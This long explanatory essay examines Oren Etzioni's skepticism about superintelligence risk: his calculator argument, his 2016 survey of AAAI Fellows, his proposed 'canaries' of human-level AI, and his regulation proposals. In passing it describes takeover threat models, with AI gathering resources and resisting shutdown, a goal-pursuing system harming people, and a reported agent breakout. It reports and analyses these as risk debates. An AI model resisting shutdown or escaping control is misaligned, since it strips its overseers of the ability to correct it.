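# Oren Etzioni's skepticism of superintelligence risk and his work against deepfakes

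## Why did Etzioni reject the fear of superintelligence, and did his 2016 survey show that experts agreed?

Oren Etzioni (born 1964) is an American computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Washington, where he began teaching in 1991. Much of his research concerns machine reading, or getting software to pull facts out of ordinary text. One of his systems indexed five billion web pages and tried to turn their sentences into knowledge that a program could use. The University of Washington, in *Oren Etzioni, Professor Emeritus*, also credits him with early work on meta-search and online comparison shopping. In 2013 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen chose him to build the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle, which Etzioni ran until late 2022. He later founded TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that fought political deepfakes, which are images, video or audio made or altered with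 AI to pass for real.

He also has money in AI. Microsoft bought one of his companies, the airfare predictor Farecast. He is a venture partner at the investment firm Madrona and technical director of the AI2 Incubator, which backs startups. He co-founded one of those startups, Vercept, which built an AI agent, a system that takes actions on a computer to reach a user's goal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought Vercept in February 2026. GeekWire's *Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit* reports that Etzioni was pleased with the "positive return" and disappointed that the team was "basically throwing in the towel". He therefore stands to gain when the public is relaxed about AI, though that doesn't show whether he is right.

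For a decade, Etzioni has argued with *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom uses the term "superintelligence" for an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. He argued that a machine of roughly human ability could help design a better one, which could do the same in turn, so AI might go from human level to superintelligence quickly. He warned that such a system would not necessarily share human values. It could be extremely good at achieving almost any goal, and gathering resources and stopping people from switching it off would help it achieve almost any of them. If the designers got the goal slightly wrong, they might not be able to correct it. Bostrom counted this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and he wanted people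 to start working on it long before such machines existed.

### The calculator argument

In December 2014, Etzioni disputed Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's public warnings about AI in an essay for the online magazine Backchannel, "AI Won't Exterminate Us — It Will Empower Us". The University of Washington reprinted the main passages in *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*.

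Etzioni wrote that the dystopian picture is wrong for one simple reason: "it equates intelligence with autonomy." By autonomy he meant having and pursuing one's own purposes. Intelligence is skill at tasks, and in his view no amount of it produces autonomy. He compared expecting AI to act on its own purposes to "saying a calculator will start making its own calculations."

Etzioni also argued that AI was at "a very early stage". The programs of 2014 could not read an elementary school textbook or pass a fourth-grade science test, and he expected many tasks that are easy for a child to remain extremely hard for software for many years. He warned that if unjustified fear led people to constrain AI, they could lose advances that would save lives. He attributed the fear to our worry about becoming irrelevant.

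In a 2017 lecture, Etzioni still compared AI to a calculator. He imagined meeting AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol the year before, at a cocktail party. He called it "a fancy calculator" and said that it can't play poker, cross the street, or discuss the game it won, and that it doesn't know it won.

The essay claims both that intelligence never brings autonomy and that AI is at an early stage. The first claim, if true, holds however capable machines become, but the second will eventually stop being true.

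Readers of LessWrong, a forum that had discussed AI risk for years, objected to the autonomy claim within two days, after SeekingEternity (2014) shared the essay there in *Etzioni*. One commenter imagined a general problem solver that is told to "make the trains run on time" and finds that the most reliable method involves getting rid of the people. Another wrote that a machine needs no ultimate goals of its own, since "the will we give it is perfectly adequate to screw us over."

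On this reasoning, a system given a goal looks for effective ways to reach it, and some of those ways hurt people. The system has no reason to avoid them unless somebody managed to write the exception into the goal. A more capable system can find more ways, including ones its designers never thought of. The machine doesn't have to want anything for itself. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) made the same point that month, arguing that our deaths could be a side effect of whatever a machine was doing, without it having to "wake up" and decide to kill us.

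This seems right, and it refutes the "one simple reason" as Etzioni phrased it. A weaker version of his argument survives, because a system that only answers questions is presumably safer than one that acts, and one LessWrong commenter conceded that nobody had rigorously shown general intelligence and autonomy to be inseparable. The reply in the same thread was that the gap is tiny in practice, because a question-answering tool becomes an agent once you put it in a loop. The industry went on to do roughly that. Vercept's own product, Vy, looked at the user's screen and carried out repetitive work in other programs. The user picked the goal and the software picked the steps, so in Etzioni's comparison, the calculator was starting at least some of its own calculations. Etzioni can still correctly say that Vy had no purposes of its own, but that point is less reassuring than it was in 2014.

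By 2016, Etzioni was not ruling the danger out. He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that it made sense to think about malevolent AI on a horizon of 50 or 100 years and more. That October, in the Scientific American interview *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he said that AI could "absolutely" spell doom for humanity over a thousand years or an indefinite future. He called the existential risks Musk talked about "decades away if not centuries away", and did not want them to distract people from the issues of jobs and weapons.

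Etzioni's concession that the danger is real on a long enough horizon does not fit well with his calculator comparison. If intelligence never turns into autonomy, and autonomy is what makes AI dangerous, then a thousand years should make no difference. Once he grants the long-term danger, his case depends on a claim about timing, which needs evidence.

Etzioni had some evidence for his skepticism from a contest at AI2, which had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass a standard eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it for months, and none scored above 60% even on the multiple-choice questions. The best programs mostly guessed based on which words tend to appear together, such as "iron" and "electricity." The result was sobering for Etzioni, who had spent his career trying to get computers to read. He also wanted to know what his colleagues thought.

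### Eighty Fellows and one question

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main US scholarly society for AI, sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it had honored for significant work, usually over ten years or more. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It asked one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows answered, a response rate of 41%. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the four options and the results, which are converted below into numbers of respondents.

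| Answer offered | Share | People | Window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | March 2026 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 | March 2041 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | never |
| Never | 25% | 20 | never |

In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, published in MIT Technology Review that September, Etzioni combined the "more than 25 years" and "never" answers. He concluded that for 74 of the 80 respondents, or 92.5%, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon." It is equally correct to say that 60 of the 80, or 75%, expected superintelligence to arrive at some point. The 54 people who answered "more than 25 years" count toward both totals.

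That row also covers a very wide range of predictions, from superintelligence in 2042 to the view of the Fellow who commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never."

The survey's strength is its respondents. Forty-four Fellows gave their names, including the deep-learning pioneer Geoff Hinton, the Turing Award winner Ed Feigenbaum, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Google's Peter Norvig. Etzioni thought Bostrom had relied on a much worse sample.

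Bostrom's main data came from a survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI or conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. Of the 549 people polled, 170 replied. The median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would do most human professions as well as a typical person by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or catastrophic outcome for humanity at about 31%.

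Etzioni objected to the Greek data, but Walsh (2017) raises a stronger objection in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. Only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the most-cited list, and the largest group, 72 people, came from conferences on building general intelligence, whose attendees you would expect to think it is coming soon. Still, the 29 most-cited researchers gave a median of 2050 for even odds of general intelligence, only ten years later than the whole sample's median of 2040.

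### Dafoe and Russell reply

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, answered in the same magazine. They were angry, and their main point is simple. Etzioni's headline was about whether experts see a threat, and he had not asked the experts about a threat. He asked them when. Müller and Bostrom did ask about outcomes, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. (Dafoe and Russell refer to these people as the top 100. Twenty-nine of them had answered.)

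Concluding that superintelligence is not a threat because it is more than 25 years away assumes that nothing that far away is a threat. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same assumption would let us ignore climate change. Russell was himself a counterexample, since he was one of the 80 respondents and had chosen "more than 25 years" but was still worried about superintelligence.

Bostrom's case also didn't depend on an early date. He had written that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was near, and he thought the expert medians in his own survey gave too little weight to late arrival. So Etzioni was trying to refute a prediction that Bostrom hadn't made. Dafoe and Russell added that the two sets of data agree anyway, because if most respondents in the older survey put even odds of human-level AI more than 25 years away, most Fellows would be expected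 to put superintelligence further away than that. Walsh, who wasn't involved in the dispute, also found the results similar when comparing the answers to Etzioni's survey with the older survey's dates for a 90% chance. But he thought Etzioni's question was too ambiguous and the answers too coarse to support many conclusions.

Etzioni had also written that gloomy predictions often ignore the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns have not forgotten about cheap electricity. They cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford as a warning against confidence that a technology is far off. In September 1933 he dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One anecdote proves little, since plenty of promised breakthroughs never came, but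 it does show that an eminent expert can be wrong to rule out a technology. Dafoe and Russell also rejected the picture of the danger that Etzioni had attacked in 2014. They argued that the risk requires no malevolent consciousness and comes from deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated this problem in 1960.

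In a short reply dated November 2, 2016, Etzioni apologized for printing an anonymous Fellow's comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said he and his two critics agreed that people should avoid personal attacks and judge AI risk by data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom. He also said his article had offered unique data. On the rest, he wrote that "time will tell." He did not address the objection that his survey question never mentioned danger.

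The body of Etzioni's article is more careful than its headline. He wrote that surveys are "notoriously sensitive to question phrasing", listed the potential risk of superintelligence among valid concerns, and concluded only that the data did not support predictions of superintelligence arriving on the foreseeable horizon. The survey supports that conclusion. By November 2019 the magazine was running the piece under a softer title, *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*, which the survey doesn't support either.

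Etzioni also overstated what the survey showed about human-level AI. In the October interview, Scientific American asked why he put human-level AI at least 25 years away. He said he had asked the Fellows when a computer would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense," but he had actually asked about something much smarter than the best people. A Fellow could have expected human-level AI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2045 and still have ticked "more than 25 years".

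### What researchers have answered since

Etzioni was right that mainstream researchers at the time expected human-level AI later than the survey Bostrom used had suggested, although his own survey could not show this. In early 2017, Walsh asked 200 authors from leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts the Müller and Bostrom question. Their median dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI were 2061 and 2065, more than two decades later than in the survey Bostrom used.

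Researchers' expectations then shifted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023, in the largest recent survey to ask AI researchers about both timing and extinction. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. But these estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the survey asked about automating every *occupation* instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116, and the two events are unlikely to be 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, adds that the people who take part may be unusually optimistic about what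 their field can achieve.

Grace and colleagues asked about danger, which Etzioni's survey had left out. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. For one version of the question, about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents. Although 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that 68% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad result. Taken at face value, these answers contradict the 2016 headline, because people who see a 5% chance of extinction do think there is a threat.

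Another survey gives Etzioni some support. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The team's account for Responsible AI UK is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. But a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still name a more immediate concern when asked what worries her most. The open question is therefore the better test of Etzioni's claim that other harms deserve the attention now, but it doesn't test his claim that experts see no threat.

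The newest forecasts of timing come from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so they don't reflect only the views of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. If it comes, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, but the evaluation group METR had already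 measured one at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

A few weeks later the same panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert said 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Such a catastrophe need not mean extinction, but these estimates are hard to square with "no threat".

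The mood has also shifted. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that progress will outrun our ability to understand or control the systems. An open letter attracts people who are already worried, so it doesn't measure opinion across the field as a survey can. But in 2016 Etzioni had asked whom you would rather trust, "the people with their hands on the pulse or Hollywood", and the signatories belong to the first group.

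Only the forecast's ten-year window has closed. No superintelligence had appeared by March 2026, and none of the 80 Fellows had chosen that window, so all of them were right about it. Six chose the window that ends in March 2041. The panel's figures for artificial general intelligence, an easier target, work out to roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039. The answer "more than 25 years" cannot prove correct before March 2041, and "never" cannot be confirmed at any date.

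## Would we get enough warning before human-level AI?

In February 2020, Etzioni turned from when dangerous AI would arrive to what we would see first. In his MIT Technology Review essay "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", he proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would warn us that human-level AI may be approaching. The name comes from the caged birds that coal miners carried because bad air would overcome a canary before a miner. Etzioni named four such achievements. None had happened yet, which he took as a sign that human-level AI was far off.

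He gave his reasons that October in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), an interview with the philosopher John Etchemendy. He was tired of an argument in which one side says catastrophe could come in five years and the other can't prove that it won't, and he wanted to put it "on a more empirical footing." This is a good reason to name canaries. The blog post *Canary signals* points out that anyone who does so makes their view of the future falsifiable by saying in advance what would make them reconsider it.

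### The four canaries

The first canary is AI that formulates its own learning problems. A teenager who wants to drive signs up for lessons, notices that she is bad at parallel parking and works out that her angle was wrong. In the machine learning of 2020, people chose the problem, labeled the data and defined what counted as an error, and the program did only "the last mile", finding statistical patterns. Etzioni said that calling this learning is like saying baby penguins know how to fish, when their parents catch the fish and regurgitate it for them. He didn't count victories at Go or poker as canaries either, because he credited them to the engineers. Etchemendy thought AI that formulates its own learning problems was the best of the four canaries. Such a system could presumably move to new tasks without a team of engineers, which is much of what "general" means in artificial general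 intelligence.

Etzioni's second canary is fully self-driving cars. Driving requires life-and-death decisions in real time among unpredictable people, and AI can fail badly in unusual situations, such as when someone in a wheelchair crosses the street. Etzioni wanted limited self-driving cars on the road as soon as they reduced accidents, but he would count only "human-level driving" as a warning.

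The third is an AI doctor. Programs could already read medical images with superhuman accuracy, but that is only a small part of the job. An AI doctor would also have to interview patients, consider complications, consult colleagues, and perform nearly as well as human doctors even in unanticipated situations.

Etzioni based the fourth on the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes the test when people can't tell its conversation from a person's. Etzioni thought a machine would pass the full test too late for it to serve as a warning. The machine would already have human-level intelligence, and many computer scientists expect superintelligence to follow quickly. Etchemendy objected that programs do well on the test by fooling people. Etzioni agreed that this was true of the test as it is usually run and said his own version would start with the SAT, the American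 college entrance exam, including the essays.

So Etzioni proposed limited versions of the test, such as Winograd schemas, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque devised. Each contains a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. Etzioni told Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, "My trophy doesn't fit into my carry-on because it is too large," and asked what to do. "It" refers to the trophy, but if you change "large" to "small", "it" refers to the bag. Alexa replied that it didn't know. If Alexa could hold "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic", he wrote, that would be the canary.

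### The argument for waiting

The essay's case against worrying now comes to this:

1. Human-level AI is very unlikely to arrive soon.
2. Canaries will collapse before it does.
3. After a collapse we will have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which red lines AI must not cross.
4. So preparation can wait until a canary collapses.

Etzioni did not number his steps. He told Etchemendy that he wasn't suggesting we "rest on our laurels", but he said that without canaries, talk of AI catastrophe was a distraction from issues such as employment and discrimination. He also wrote that until the canaries start dying, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, "is entirely correct" that worrying about evil AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

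Etzioni rejected the reply that even a small chance of catastrophe is worth preparing for. He called it silly and compared it to the wager of the 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that you should act as if God exists because otherwise you risk everlasting hell. If the harm is infinite, its probability no longer matters, and you can justify anything. For example, the same reasoning would justify obeying a god who sends people to hell for every Christian act, because such a god might exist.

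This is a fair objection to arguments based on a tiny probability of infinite harm, but few people worried about AI were making such arguments. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know…"*, a passage-by-passage reply on LessWrong, put the chance of human-level AI arriving soon well above the chance of a car accident today, and people still wear seatbelts and buy insurance. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, Aryeh Englander (2020) doubted that there is any principled line between risks worth acting on and Pascalian ones. In Etzioni's own 2016 survey, 7.5% of respondents expected superintelligence within 10 to 25 years, and people would not dismiss a 7.5% chance of a house fire as Pascalian.

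### How far off does it look?

Etzioni was confident that human-level AI was far away mainly because of what AI could not yet do. He wrote that we were "decades away" from the versatile abilities of a five-year-old. The LessWrong reply criticized him for relying on intuition while accusing Bostrom of speculating.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had attacked this kind of confidence in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that powered flight would take another fifty years, and he and his brother managed it in two. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but in 1942 he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argued that when people don't know how to do something, it feels fifty years away, whether the breakthrough is fifty years off or two.

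He chose his examples selectively, and he granted that people who said flight was decades away were often right. His argument supports uncertainty about timing but gives no reason to think human-level AI is close. Even so, that uncertainty is a problem for Etzioni, whose position depended on an early arrival being very improbable.

Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. A few months later, a new result on the schemas reached about 70%.

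### Would anyone agree that a canary had collapsed?

Yudkowsky's main point was about how people react to warnings. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley put groups of three students in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups didn't report it. In later versions, students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. A fire alarm is useful because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would come with "no fire alarm that is not an actual running AGI", only signs that, like the smoke, people can always explain away.

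People are sometimes right to explain away such achievements. Many had expected a computer to need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion, but Deep Blue's win in 1997 mostly taught us that chess is easier than it looks. Yudkowsky argued that this will happen often, because the first impressive tasks AI masters will be the ones whose difficulty we had most overestimated. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer from an AI safety site, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as proposed signs of imminent human-level AI that AI has since achieved without convincing most people.

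In his essay, Etzioni partly answers Yudkowsky, who had complained that nobody had both described such an alarm and argued convincingly for how much time it would leave. Etzioni named his signs in advance but never said how much time they would leave.

### The missing argument for "ample time"

Everything else in the essay depends on the claim that we would have ample time to prepare. If that is true, the other premises hardly matter, because we could be wrong about when human-level AI will arrive and still prepare. Otherwise, we would be too late even if a canary worked perfectly. Etzioni gave the claim one sentence and didn't estimate how many years we would have or how long designing an off-switch might take.

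Etzioni's promise of plenty of time is also hard to reconcile with his choice of canaries. The LessWrong reply agreed that an AI doctor would show that human-level AI was not far away, then asked how he could promise plenty of time after one appeared. The closer a feat comes to requiring human-level ability, the more it tells us about how near human-level AI is, but the less time it leaves. Machines mastered chess decades early, which left plenty of time but told us little. Etzioni himself rejected the full Turing test because it would come too late, and it isn't obvious that a machine with a doctor's whole range of abilities would come much earlier.

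The reply, which appeared as COVID-19 was beginning to spread, compared Etzioni's logic to funding pandemic preparation only after a local outbreak has begun. One commenter added that some safety work is useful only if people do it early, such as finding out which of today's research paths leads to AI that we can control. The field may already have chosen a path by the time a canary collapses.

Englander partly supported Etzioni's argument. He said engineers would have to solve smaller versions of the safety problem before self-driving cars and AI doctors came into ordinary use, so some preparation would happen along the way. But Englander wasn't sure those solutions would carry over to human-level AI. He also noted that companies might develop the abilities and hold them back for safety reasons, in which case outsiders would miss the warning.

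People also might not use the time a warning gave them. Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure" holds that a society careless enough to ignore a foreseeable danger will not become competent when a warning comes. This seems too strong, since disasters sometimes lead to better rules. But Etzioni's argument depends on the assumption that we would recognize the collapse and respond well, and he didn't defend it.

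### Canaries from a map

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), published a year after the essay, the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a more systematic way to choose canaries. They cited Etzioni's essay as an earlier use of the term. In their method, experts first identify what current AI cannot do, and each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then map the milestones, drawing an arrow from one to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. The canaries are the milestones with many arrows leading out of them, or the bottlenecks that everything beyond them depends on.

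To try it out, they used interviews that Cremer had conducted with 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. Their map suggested three candidates:

- representing things in separate, abstract parts that a system can recombine, which they thought underlies grammar and mathematical reasoning
- flexible memory, which would help a system keep learning and revise old interpretations
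- reasoning about things that are not visible in a scene, such as someone's intentions

None of the three is on Etzioni's list. Yudkowsky had predicted this too, writing that the next person to propose an alarm would "say something completely different."

The method improves on one author's list by giving a reason for each canary, so readers can dispute a particular arrow. It also tends to pick abilities that come early, because it looks for those that other abilities depend on, whereas driving and practicing medicine are whole jobs that need many abilities at once. However, it is much harder to agree on whether a program has flexible memory than on whether a car has no driver.

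Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that they took the milestones from interviews but drew the arrows between them on their own, so their three candidate canaries only illustrate the method. They also acknowledged that the method assumes a time lag between milestones, and that in some cases a canary ability could lead to "very rapid progress" on the next ones. A better way of choosing canaries would therefore not be enough to support the claim about ample time.

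### The canaries in late 2026

| Canary | What Etzioni required | Collapsed? |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Substantive dialogue on a rich topic | Yes |
| Self-driving cars | Human-level driving | In part |
| AI doctors | Close to a doctor's abilities across the job | In small part |
| Learning problems | AI that identifies, frames and shapes them itself | In part |

AI was already making progress on Etzioni's language canary before the essay came out. A commenter on LessWrong noted that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had raised the best Winograd score from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people. Later in 2019, researchers at AI2, which Etzioni was running, reported a score of about 90%. They doubted that the program had acquired common sense, and built a harder test. Leading chatbots can now discuss almost any rich topic at length, which is what Etzioni asked for. They have also met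 the first requirement of his stricter Turing test. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 on the SAT's reading and writing section and 700 on math.

Models are still unreliable, especially with pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The test is somewhat biased against the models, because it was built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuition about images, still lists misjudged size, distance or fit among the common causes of failure, so a model that understands the trophy sentence may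 still be wrong about a photograph of the trophy and the bag. The gap between models and people has nearly closed in text. SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning and trick questions, has crossed out its claim that ordinary people beat every model, though its human score of 83.7% comes from only nine people.

These failures matter if you are deciding what to trust a model with. But they don't rule out Etzioni's warning sign, because he asked for a substantive conversation, not a flawless one.

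Self-driving cars have met the lower of his two standards. By 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, was running driverless taxis in several American cities, and its published data showed fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same places. But Waymo keeps its cars inside areas it has prepared for, which makes the problem easier, while a human driver can cope with an unfamiliar town. Driving may be another case like chess, since Waymo has automated a good deal of human work without building anything close to general intelligence. This suggests that driving was a worse canary than Etzioni thought.

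AI doctors have further to go. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot program in which software from Doctronic renews routine prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. This gives the software real medical authority, but somebody has already examined these patients and chosen the drug, which Etzioni's AI doctor would also have to do.

The canary about learning problems is the most important and the hardest to judge. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models plan AI research. On each of eight tasks, a model designed experiments, a separate coding agent carried them out, and the model interpreted the results. The coding agent was the same in every run, and at least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, meaning that it typically needed less than half the computing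 time to reach the same score, though the uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

In one variation, Jaffe and Sherburn hid how they would score the work. The two models they tried this on, both older than Opus 5.5, built their own test data in almost every run. Their efficiency fell by roughly half, but they were deciding how to measure success, which is part of what Etzioni said people always did for the machine. He wrote in 2020 that machines could not even remotely replicate any of the steps in human learning, which is no longer true.

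People still chose the problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure whether a model can pick one worth solving. They found no experiment with a truly new component among 540 of the models' final submissions, but the human experts' submissions contained none either. *IdeaTaste* (2026) provides better evidence by comparing the research ideas that AI agents propose with the papers that people went on to write. When the AI proposals diverged from the human papers, expert judges found them less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that had also diverged. So this canary has collapsed for working on a problem, but not yet for choosing one.

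Etzioni told Etchemendy in October 2020 that the canaries "haven't yet fallen". He does not appear to have said publicly since then that any has fallen, although he still writes about AI risk and discussed that summer's breakout by OpenAI's agents in *Etzioni on AI* (2026). By the terms of his essay, he should have stopped agreeing with Ng when the language canary fell.

That collapse is also when the ample time should have started. If we date it to GPT-4 in 2023, we have had more than three years without human-level AI, which counts somewhat in his favor. People disagree about how much time is left. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in a November lecture that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

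Etzioni also overlooked a difference between the learning canary and the others. An AI that is good at AI research brings human-level AI closer, which a driverless taxi doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that better research judgment alone could sustain runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that small tasks with quick, clear scores resemble research at a leading lab. But if they are even roughly right, the same progress that sets off Etzioni's best canary would also leave less time to respond than he was counting on.

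## What does Etzioni think should be done about dangerous AI, and did the break-ins of 2026 change his view?

Etzioni was willing to wait for a warning sign, or "canary", only in the case of human-level AI. He has proposed ways to control existing AI since at least 2016, when he and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, called for AI systems that would oversee other AI systems. UW CSE's *We need "AI guardians" that adhere to human law and values* (2016) quotes their reasoning that every society has had oversight, such as supervisors for workers and principals for schoolteachers.

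### Three rules and an oath

In September 2017, in a New York Times essay called "How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence", Etzioni proposed three rules:

1. An AI system is subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator.
2. It must disclose that it is not human.
3. It may not keep or reveal confidential information without explicit approval from the source.

Etzioni wanted rules more practical than Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which begin by forbidding a robot to let a human being come to harm. In his lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* that October, he explained that it takes common sense to know what counts as harm, and machines had almost none. *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* (Etzioni, 2018) gives the example of "Don't stab people," which sounds clear but doesn't account for a child who needs a vaccination. Under Etzioni's own rules, the machine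 doesn't have to understand harm, because a person is responsible for what it does.

The 2018 article added a ban on AI weapons and a rule that AI must not worsen existing bias. Etzioni wanted existing agencies to enforce the rules for products such as cars and medical devices. He wanted them to leave AI research alone, because AI is hard to define and other countries would continue their research anyway.

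That year he also published an oath for people who build AI, modeled on the one doctors take. VentureBeat quoted its line "My responsibility includes these related problems" and urged the field to agree on an oath of its own.

The confidentiality rule is the hardest to apply. Etzioni admitted that it was a fairly radical departure from US policy and would need new legislation. Hibbard (2017), in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, considered it the most important of the three rules, but pointed out that to be of much use, AI will need to know all about its users and the people they deal with. Anyone who asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel with a friend passes on what the friend said without the friend's permission.

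### Who answers when nobody meant any harm?

All these proposals rest on the idea that responsibility stays with people. Etzioni told a House subcommittee that "AI did it" is not an excuse (*Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni*, 2018).

His own test case was a driverless car that crashes. The owner is responsible immediately, and if a defect contributed, the manufacturer shares the blame in proportion. This works fairly well because the victim knows whom to sue. Liability for accidents also mostly depends on whether somebody was careless or a product was faulty, so it hardly matters that nobody wanted a crash.

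Etzioni's first rule works less well where the law depends on intent. In the US, a person who gets into a company's computers without permission generally commits a crime only if she meant to. If a program does this and nobody at the company that built it knew, the rule puts the builder under the same law as a human intruder but leaves open whose intent a court should look for.

Liability is also imposed only after the damage is done. The prospect of it gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand, but only up to the amount they could be made to pay. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, observed that governments usually regulate an industry after something bad has happened, and that many people would rather not wait for that with AI. Waiting is tolerable for car crashes but useless against an existential risk, because nobody would survive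 to sue.

### What he said in 2023

Others wanted to go much further in 2023. An open letter that March asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

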